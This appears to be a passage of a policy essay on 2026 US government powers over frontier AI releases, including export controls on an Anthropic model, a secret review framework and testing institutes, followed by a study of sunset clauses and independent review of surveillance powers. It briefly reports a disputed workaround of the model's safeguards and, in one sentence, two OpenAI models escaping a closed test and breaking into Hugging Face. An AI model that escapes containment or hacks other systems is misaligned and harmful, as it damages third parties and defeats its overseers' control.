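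The law fits this use badly, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreign national and did not explain which military uses it meant. Export rules also cover showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but only when someone "releases" the technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

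Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation, training a copy of a model on huge numbers of its answers. But a skilled engineer can also reverse-engineer a program from its machine-readable form, and the export rules do not treat showing that form to a foreigner as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it. Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled information if they help someone build a hacking tool.

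The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the workaround made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

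Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. It later tried the report's one demonstration of an attack on a range of other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It also reported that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

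Nearly all the public technical detail comes from the company, which had a lot to lose. The government published neither its evidence nor the letter, which Bloomberg printed four days later. The libertarian Cato Institute considered it a bad sign for the rule of law that so few facts were known. The choice of target also raised doubts because, according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. This does not prove retaliation, but a published rule covering every comparable model would have removed much of the suspicion.

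Some accountability followed in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, answered questions at a House budget hearing. He told members that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require one to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler tied the voluntary programme to a compulsory power, answering that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

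A legal-technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the government withdraws the challenged order, so a judge may never decide whether using a chatbot is an export.

### Release by permission

The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, the company agreed to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for government testing. It gave no end date for these commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard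 Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. He may have meant only the new safeguards, but "alignment" could cover far more than hacking.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited release and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". No law prevented a full launch, but OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its best product two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to comply. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the programme voluntary in name only. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

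Trump's opponents were not the only ones to make this complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes it too, and adds that "nobody knows", including the administration, what a company must do to get approval. A company that doesn't know the standard can't design its product to meet it, and has to guess what will satisfy particular officials.

The framework that might have answered this question was ready by early August. Officials presented it to invited companies but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, describes two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson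 of the Abundance Institute accepted that the test might need to be secret but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right, because hackers would gain nothing from knowing the deadline for a reply or the procedure for challenging a decision.

Officials also told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which were exempt in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

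The measure gives this result for the government's control over the release of frontier models.

| Feature | As signed, 2 June 2026 | In practice by mid-October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect networks from AI-assisted hacking and keep the American lead in AI | Much the same, with vaguer talk of American interests | Little |
| Targets | Models that developers choose to submit | Also two Anthropic models under compulsory controls and an OpenAI model held back on request | Wider |
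| Tools | Tests and up to 30 days of early access | Also a licence requirement and requests to limit a launch | Wider |
| Secrecy | The test | The test, the framework and the list of trusted partners | Wider |
| Duration | No end date | No end date, though the controls on Fable lasted only 18 days | None |

The table combines two legally separate powers, since the export controls rest on a 2018 law and the order itself never grew. But Kessler presented the controls as what companies would face if they did not follow the order's voluntary path, so a developer has to plan for both. Congress voted for neither the order nor the new reading of export law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes that reading as an expansion from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model.

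### The testing institutes change their names

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tested advanced models and wrote guidance on them. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

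Lutnick narrowed the centre's focus to demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but widened its remit to include foreign AI systems. He also told it to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The following month, the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the centre to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That autumn, the centre's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek included counting how often they repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives.

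After it was renamed, the centre still relied on voluntary agreements and could not block a release, so the change mostly gave its testing work a new label, dropped some concerns about social harm and added the study of rivals. The count of political narratives deserves the most attention, because it has government staff deciding which political claims are misleading. It is still a modest step, since the centre only published its results and restricted nobody.

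The larger change was in what other officials could do with CAISI's findings. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, he replied that this was CAISI's job. A testing body with no powers can have great influence if another agency acts on its conclusions. The June order, however, gave the NSA the leading role and NIST only a consulting one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should define each agency's task by statute and make CAISI the lead evaluator.

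Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and producing child abuse images. Much of its earlier work continued, and its researchers led the large British study of what makes chatbots politically persuasive, published after the name change. The institute also had no power to stop the release of a model under either name, so the change is not a strong example of mandate expansion.

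### Did democracy justify any of this?

Appeals to democracy played very little part in justifying the American measures. Executive Order 14409 contains neither "democracy" nor "elections". It refers to hacking, intellectual property, American leadership and the need to confront "any and all threats to our country". Commerce defended the Fable controls on grounds of security and keeping the country's lead in AI. The evidence for another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the flaw in Fable, comes from anonymous sources. Lutnick did mention censorship when he renamed the testing centre, but as a reason for the government to regulate less.

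Democracy appeared mainly in arguments for limiting or sharing the new power. On the day the order was signed, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal arguing that decisions about advanced AI should come from "democratic processes". The Center for American Progress imagined an administration that secretly made the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluded the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the framework was unpublished.

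The strict form of the five-premise argument therefore fails at its first premise in the most important American test, because the threat was framed as one to the nation and its computer networks, not to democracy. If "the nation" replaces "democracy", the rest of the argument fits better, though still imperfectly. Officials treated ordinary rule-making as too slow, and the companies whose cooperation they needed complied. Targets, tools and secrecy all grew. But the compulsory controls ended in less than three weeks, and Congress, the press and a lawsuit all put some pressure on the officials responsible.

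The danger was also real, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the warnings about hacking as a pretext. Within weeks, in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days.

Warnings about deceived voters mostly led to election laws that legislatures debated and judges could read and sometimes strike down, while warnings about hacking led to a classified threshold and a private letter. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a test of hacking ability is more sensitive than a definition of a deepfake. Even so, cybersecurity measures are the first place to look for unaccountable authority over AI, though almost nobody mentions democracy there.

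### Leicht's case for spreading the power

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks governments will inevitably securitize AI and that critics should focus on who holds the resulting power. States have usually taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. They failed to control encryption in the 1990s because the software spread too easily, but advanced AI depends on large data centres, heavy investment and government goodwill. Governments could also use advanced AI to monitor chips and detect competing projects.

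In his account, the process can happen without anyone having bad intentions. Officials ask a company to include them in its decisions, and the company agrees, partly to avoid something worse and partly because it worries about its own product. Companies can offer only probabilities, for example that few people will find a way around the safeguards, and these don't satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened minister. Each incident leads to a restriction that critics only partly reverse. Once the important information becomes classified, intelligence agencies can argue that nobody else knows enough to decide.

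He expects the NSA's early look at models to become a form of control without any formal decision. An official who dislikes a model could slow the tests, or return a call on Monday instead of Friday. The company would lose days or weeks and have no ruling to challenge.

To limit this, Leicht proposes dividing the power in three ways. Civilian agencies such as CAISI would share the work with the intelligence agencies, so that political oversight remains possible. Congress would soon pass a modest law, such as the FRONTIER Act, to contain presidential discretion. Outside evaluators would become better at testing than the NSA, which would undercut the claim that only secret agencies are competent. He thinks people who fear AI and people who want it to advance quickly could both support this, since neither group trusts the security agencies to get the balance right.

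The evidence fits Leicht's mechanism better than his claim of inevitability. After the Fable affair, the compulsory controls disappeared, while the company's commitments and Kessler's warning remained. But Trump repealed Biden's order outright, withdrew the rule on model weights and cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Leicht can describe each reversal as a pause before further growth, which makes his claim hard to disprove. A fairer test would be whether any of the growth since June is lastingly reversed, for example by publishing the framework.

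His first remedy, civilian control, is also weaker than it looks. The most drastic step so far, a secret letter to a single company, came from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency that also houses CAISI. Civilian control did not prevent it, because no other department had to agree and no public rule bound the secretary. His argument about Congress is stronger. He concedes that laws passed in alarm often give the executive more power, citing the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks. He therefore wants Congress to pass a law, even an imperfect one, before the next serious incident.

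### Do companies warn in order to rule?

Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to steer the body meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves, because rules can keep competitors out. Critics of the leading AI companies apply this to warnings of catastrophe, arguing that a company that calls its technology too dangerous for ordinary rules is likely to be asked to help write special ones, and will write them to suit itself.

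Some of the record supports them. Anthropic worked with officials for ten weeks while the officials developed the approach behind the June order. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. Nvidia, a major developer of open-weight models, attended the August meetings, though. But small companies that were not invited have not seen the threshold, so they cannot prepare for it.

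OpenAI's June proposal would also benefit OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that it would copy several state laws into federal law and then override the states. A single national rule spares a large company from negotiating with one legislature after another, but it also prevents states from acting when Congress will not. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is. Officials need such a scale, and the Fable dispute might have gone better with one, but it would also let companies decide when the government should worry about their products.

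Anthropic was the first company to suffer from the new power, which counts against the charge that AI executives issue warnings to gain control. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar power that would let the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The new power came without that protection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news".

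A sincere warning can also be profitable, so motives are a poor guide here. Better tests are who can read a rule, whether it applies equally to all comparable models, and whether it costs small companies much more than large ones. The framework is secret, so it does badly on the first test and cannot be judged on the other two.

Supporters of public powers reply that AI companies already hold unaccountable authority. Before the government intervened, Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own networks. It also decided how many harmless requests Fable's filters would block, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It gave sensible reasons for these decisions, but an organisation left off the Mythos list had nowhere to appeal. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test that led to the break-in. Customers can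 leave, and victims can sue after the damage, but neither can make a company justify a release beforehand.

This is a good argument for some public power over frontier models, but it does not support the 2026 arrangement, in which officials and companies choose the trusted partners together and the organisations they reject still cannot see the criteria. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict models.

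The commitments Anthropic made when Fable returned could make the company and the government more reluctant to criticize each other. Anthropic will supply staff and computing power for the government's tests, so the examiners will depend partly on the company they examine. Anthropic needs the examiners' goodwill each time it launches an important model. If a test misses a serious flaw, both will have reasons to keep quiet about it.

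## Sunset clauses: powers that expire unless renewed

Executive Order 14409 and the promises Anthropic made when Fable returned have no end date, so they continue until somebody ends them. A power with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to find the votes.

Sunset clauses matter a great deal in the United States because the president can veto a repeal but not an expiry. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) gives the example of the 2002 law authorising the invasion of Iraq, which had no sunset. In 2020 the Senate voted 55 to 45 and the House 227 to 186 to stop President Trump from using force against Iran without their approval, and he vetoed the resolution. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the Iraq law, but the Senate never voted.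 If the law had been about to expire, the House vote alone would have ended it, since renewal needs both chambers. Lauenroth assumes that members would have voted the same way if they had known their votes would take effect at once, which is doubtful.

Lawmakers put expiry dates on laws long before the term "sunset clause" existed. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, according to Prospect. The date suited Adams's party, which had used the act against its opponents and never had to face it in opposition. *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses*, a book by Antonios Kouroutakis, traces the term to Common Cause, an American group that campaigned for accountable government after Watergate. The group wanted expiry dates so that officials and legislators would regularly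 evaluate government agencies.

Other safeguards can look like sunsets, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Safeguard | What happens if the legislature does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power ends | US surveillance under Section 702 |
| Review clause | Someone examines the power, which continues | The EU's AI Act |
| Reporting duty | The holder describes how it used the power, which continues | The Commission's yearly report to the European Parliament on crisis measures |
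| Time limit on an order | The order ends, but the holder can issue another | The three-month limit on each of those crisis measures |

The yearly renewal of American national emergencies is not a sunset in this sense either, because the president who holds the powers also renews them.

### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Before then, the Justice Department was trying to make some of them permanent, according to the digital rights group EFF. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent.

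Two provisions still had expiry dates. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Section 215 allowed secret court orders for business records. Congress renewed them together with a "lone wolf" provision from 2004, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, lists these renewals.

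| New expiry date | How Congress extended the provisions |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2006 | Stopgap |
| 31 December 2009 | Full renewal, with new limits on Section 215 |
| 28 February 2010 | A section of the defence spending act |
| 28 February 2011 | No changes |
| 27 May 2011 | No changes |
| 1 June 2015 | No changes |
| 15 December 2019 | USA FREEDOM Act, passed one day after the provisions lapsed, with new limits |
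| 15 March 2020 | A section of a general spending bill |

Section 215 shows that these votes could miss how a power was used. Before 2001, investigators could demand records from only four types of business, such as car hire firms, and needed specific facts linking the subject of the records to a foreign power. The PATRIOT Act extended this to "any tangible thing" and dropped the need for such facts. The 2006 renewal required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation. The NSA then used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, on the theory that all of them might be relevant.

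Congress extended the provision four times between late 2009 and 2011, while the bulk collection was going on. Members could learn about the programme in secret but could not discuss it with voters. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press. The 2015 expiry date then forced Congress to respond, and the USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, critics might still have won that change, but they would have needed enough votes to overcome a possible veto.

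The three provisions lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks. The House and Senate had passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened to veto it. Liu explains that the powers still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date and to offences committed before it.

### Section 702 and its 2026 expiry date

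Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is arguably better evidence that sunsets work. Since 2008 it has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each person. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

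Congress renewed the section in 2012 without major changes, then added protections for Americans when it renewed it again in January 2018 and April 2024. The 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American's data, made audits compulsory and barred political appointees from approving searches. Before the 2024 vote, the government declassified an unprecedented number of documents to make its case. Lauenroth points out that neither the 2018 nor the 2024 renewal won two-thirds of either chamber, so a separate bill with the same protections might not have survived a veto. The vote totals don't settle this, because some members voted against the renewals to seek stronger protections and might have supported a separate bill.

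FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The sunset probably caused only part of the drop, because the 2024 law mostly wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into statute. But the FBI had a strong reason to improve those procedures while Congress was considering whether to end the programme.

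The next expiry date was 20 April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18 months Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the section by ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up, according to The Washington Times (2026). Congress instead agreed to extend the section by another six weeks. By June congressional Democrats were blocking a further extension because Trump had appointed Bill Pulte, whom they considered a loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power*, 2026). The House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June, and the section expired the next day.

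Collection continued despite the lapse. A special court approves the government's procedures for a year at a time, and it had done so in March. Under the law's transition rules, the existing orders stay in force until they expire, probably on 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that the court can still force companies to comply, and that companies keep their legal protection when they do. However, Defense One (2026) reports doubts about whether agencies could add new targets under the old approvals.

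If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Getting orders for hundreds of thousands of targets would be slow. The chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees have instead suggested an executive order authorising surveillance "if necessary" to fill the gap. With such an order, the sunset could leave the public worse off, because surveillance would move from a statute that provides for court oversight and published statistics to an order that the president wrote alone.

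The government has a serious case for renewing Section 702. It says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a statement from the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing the power would put troops at risk. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, wanted to do this before the newly elected members took their seats. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected and asked Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The negotiators had not reached an agreement by 18 November.

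### Britain's temporary laws

Britain has renewed temporary terrorism powers for much longer. In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian. They were due to expire after six months.

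The powers began with a six-month limit, but Parliament kept renewing them and passed replacement acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, moving to yearly renewal. The debates were usually short. For years from 1983, the Labour opposition voted against renewal, but the Conservative majority outvoted it. The yearly vote did once make it easy to drop a power, when a Labour government let the ban on entering Great Britain lapse in 1998. But in 2000, after a quarter of a century, Parliament replaced the temporary acts with a permanent Terrorism Act.

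Some of these renewals may have been justified, since the Irish Republican Army continued its bombing campaign into the 1990s. A long run of renewals could reflect either habit or a persistent danger. Uncontested votes are stronger evidence of habit. In October 2016 the House of Commons extended the home secretary's power to restrict terrorism suspects for another five years without any debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

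### Why renewal becomes a habit

A legislator who lets a security power lapse can be blamed for the next attack, but one who renews it rarely has to answer for the innocent people it affects, because most of them never learn that officials used it. Fear of blame therefore gives legislators a strong reason to vote for renewal, although Lauenroth thinks a sunset overcomes this timidity by forcing them to take a position.

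The holder of the power also has most of the information. FindLaw reports that, before the first PATRIOT Act renewal, the Justice Department had still not fully reported on its use of the expiring provisions, according to a file released by the Republican senator Jon Kyl. Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that optimism about sunsets underestimates the president's influence over counter-terrorism policy and relies on mistaken assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date. If the threat persists, legislators will face much the same pressure as when they first passed the law. The same would be true of powers over AI.

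A power can last a long time even if every renewal vote could end it. Suppose, for illustration, that a power must be renewed every two years and that each vote has a 90% chance of succeeding, whatever happened in earlier votes. The chance that it survives five renewals is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so it is more likely than not to last more than a decade.

Shorter terms can make a power more likely to lapse, but frequent votes can also become routine. If each yearly vote has a 0.9 chance of renewing the power, it survives ten votes with probability 0.35. If routine raises that chance to 0.99, it survives ten votes with probability 0.90. That is higher than the 0.81 probability of surviving two votes in the same decade, five years apart, each with a 0.9 chance of renewal. A legislature therefore gains little from voting often if it stops looking closely, which is roughly what happened in Britain.

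### Does an expiry date make a harsh power easier to pass?

Berman's more serious charge is that sunsets help to pass the bad laws they are meant to correct. A legislator who doubts a severe measure may vote for it because it is temporary, and Congress may then renew it anyway. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, record a similar complaint, that an expiry date is the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through parliament.

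Lauenroth replies that legislatures overreact to attacks with or without sunsets. The 2001 law authorising force against those behind the September 11 attacks had no expiry date, and presidents extended it to groups that did not exist at the time. On this view, Congress adds a sunset because it suspects it may be overreacting.

His example shows that overreaction can happen without a sunset clause, but not that such clauses never win votes for a measure that would otherwise fail. The PATRIOT Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, so it hardly needed any votes a sunset clause might have won. An expiry date may affect a law's contents more than its chances of passing, because legislators who expect to revisit the law may insist less on limits at the start. Nobody knows how they would have voted on the same text without an expiry date, so both sides rely on examples.

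Australia's experience supports both of them. In 2003 its parliament gave the domestic intelligence service, ASIO, the power to detain people for questioning, with an expiry date that it later extended. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) expected the next renewal to depend on politics, whatever an official reviewer might recommend. Parliament did extend the powers again, but in 2020 it abolished the detention power, which ASIO had never used, and kept a power of compulsory questioning. The reviews eventually had some effect, though it took 17 years to remove the detention power.

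### Rising thresholds

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, designed a sunset clause that becomes harder to renew over time. Under his proposal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the executive can act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack, until the legislature can meet. A simple majority can then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version.

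Take an invented chamber with 100 seats, 58 of them held by the government, whose members always vote for the emergency.

| Vote | Extends the emergency by | Votes needed | Opposition votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial approval | 2–3 months | 51 | 0 |
| First extension | 2 months | 60 | 2 |
| Second extension | 2 months | 70 | 12 |
| Later extensions | 2 months each | 80 | 22 |

If renewal needed only a simple majority, the 58 government members could keep the emergency going until they lost an election. Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency ends at the first extension vote if the opposition is united against it. If 21 of the 42 opposition members remain alarmed enough to support it, it lasts six or seven months, until a 79 to 21 vote falls one short of the required supermajority.

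Ackerman expects the rule to affect how officials behave long before the last vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. A governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's only protector if the emergency depends on its rivals' votes. Members who initially voted for the emergency can later oppose it without looking weak on terrorism. Because the executive would be tempted to hide its mistakes to keep the opposition's votes, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents.

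The danger is that a minority could end a power the country still needs. In the example, 21 members could overrule 79. Lauenroth answers the objection about deadlock by saying that democracies normally require majority support, but that cannot justify requiring 80%. A deadline can also become a bargaining tool, as in the fight over Section 702. The Democrats who blocked its extension in June were objecting to an official's appointment, and Ackerman's rule would give such leverage to a smaller group.

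Ackerman replies that an overwhelming majority would still support an emergency if terrorists kept striking with devastating effect. That may be right for bombings, which everyone can see, but it is less convincing when the evidence is secret or the harm has not yet happened. He also proposes that the threshold should fall only gradually after an emergency ends, so a government that had just lost a vote at 80% would need 80% again if a new attack came the following month. An exception for new attacks would fix this, though officials might then argue over what counts as new.

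He thinks a fixed end date would be worse. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 90 days plus one 60-day extension, regardless of circumstances, and he thinks such a rule encourages officials to break the law. Rising thresholds make the most sense for powers that suspend ordinary rights, such as detention without the usual evidence. If a danger is likely to last for years, the legislature can use the months of emergency to pass a permanent law with normal safeguards.

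### Reforming the National Emergencies Act

American reformers propose weaker limits than Ackerman does. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, would end a president's emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it, and would require Congress, rather than the president, to renew it each year. The House passed a similar rule in 2021 as part of a wider bill that the Senate never took up. Committees in both chambers approved versions in 2024 with support from both parties, but Congress has not enacted one.

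Such a law would have ended Trump's 2019 border emergency despite his veto. It would also let the president act at once, which is the main advantage of emergency powers. But a party that controls both chambers would probably approve whatever its president declared, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

Versions of the bill have generally exempted emergencies that serve only to impose sanctions. This leaves many old emergencies in place, but if Congress had to vote on dozens of renewals a year, it would soon approve them without reading them. Any exemption should be narrow, because Trump also based his rejected tariffs on the 1977 sanctions law.

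### What makes a sunset effective

Legislators need evidence before they vote on renewing a power. De Vries and Molloy conclude in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws* that sunset clauses can restore democratic accountability only with high-quality reviews based on evidence. For a surveillance or detention power, that means publishing how often officials used it, what kinds of people they used it on, what they found, and any court rulings that interpret it. The US government did much of this before the 2024 renewal of Section 702 but less in 2026. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked it to publish the March court order within 15 days, but the order was still unpublished in December.

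Each power also needs its own vote. Congress renewed the lone wolf provision together with the other two for years, although the Justice Department acknowledged never having used it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit and a Commons vote every six months, but MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a package. An MP who objected to one power would have had to vote against help for hospitals as well. In September 2020, MPs kept the powers by 330 votes to 24 after a 90-minute debate. The two-year limit worked better, since most of the temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

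Renewals inside unrelated bills cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. Congress extended the PATRIOT Act provisions through spending laws in 2009 and 2019, and extended Section 702 through the defence act in December 2023. A member who wants to stop the surveillance then has to vote against soldiers' pay as well. Civil society groups that opposed another such renewal in 2026 called the practice "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Because the defence bill is one of the few that Congress reliably passes, supporters can make a good case for using it for a short extension when time runs out, but not for a renewal of several years.

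Ending the authority is also not enough if officials keep what they obtained with it. When Section 702 expired, existing orders stayed in force, and agencies could keep searching the messages they had already collected. Some delay is reasonable, since investigators could lose track of a real plot if every investigation stopped immediately. A sunset clause could allow a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to finish urgent cases. After that, agencies would have to delete the data or get a court order for each further search.

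Secrecy needs an end date for the same reason. If Congress had let Section 215 expire in 2011, the government could have kept its use of the law to collect phone records classified, and Congress could have restored the same wording later without the public knowing what it had allowed. If a sunset clause required officials to publish the main legal interpretations and usage figures before each vote, with names and methods removed, voters could judge both the power and the legislators who renewed it.

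## Independent review: who can check the holder of a power

Legislators who vote on renewing a power mostly rely on its holders to report how they have used it. Independent review gives that job to someone else. A fully independent reviewer is someone the holder of the power does not appoint, pay, dismiss or censor. Few reviewers meet that standard, so it helps to break independence into parts that an observer can check separately.

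Independent review depends on the rules for the reviewer's appointment, dismissal and budget, and on the reviewer's access to secret material, freedom to publish and power to compel change. A weakness in one can cancel strength in another. For example, a reviewer with full access to secret files may write cautiously if a minister can dismiss them, and protection from dismissal is of little use to a reviewer who can't see the files.

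Courts and standing reviewers check different things. A court decides whether one use of a power was lawful, and officials must obey its ruling. But judges wait for someone to sue, and that person must know about the decision and show that it caused harm. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* could not show that the government had caused theirs. A standing reviewer studies the whole regime, including the uses nobody complained about, and can ask whether the power is worth having. French judges ruled on individual house arrests after the 2015 attacks, but they could not decide in any single lawsuit whether more than 4,400 searches had found enough to justify them. But officials can usually ignore a standing reviewer's advice.

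### Britain's reviewer and America's board

Britain and the United States each have a standing reviewer of counter-terrorism powers. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is one person, usually a senior barrister, who works part-time with a small staff. The American reviewer is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress created it after the commission on the September 2001 attacks recommended it, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* describes the board's job as analysing the executive's counter-terrorism actions and reporting on whether they adequately protect privacy and civil liberties.

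| | UK Independent Reviewer | US oversight board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The home secretary, whose department uses many of the powers | The president, with Senate approval, and at most three of five members from one party |
| Dismissal | No protection in the statute | Six-year terms, but no express protection in the statute |
| Budget | The Home Office pays | Congress votes the money |
| Secret material | Security clearance and access by long practice | A legal right to agency records |
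| Publication | The home secretary receives each report and must lay it before Parliament | The board publishes as much as secrecy allows |
| Power to compel change | None | None |

The American board is formally more independent in most of these respects, but it has often lacked members, while the British office has worked for decades with only short gaps. British ministers have mostly chosen well-regarded lawyers and let them criticise, perhaps because dismissing one would cause a scandal. This restraint is a custom, and a government willing to accept the scandal could abandon it.

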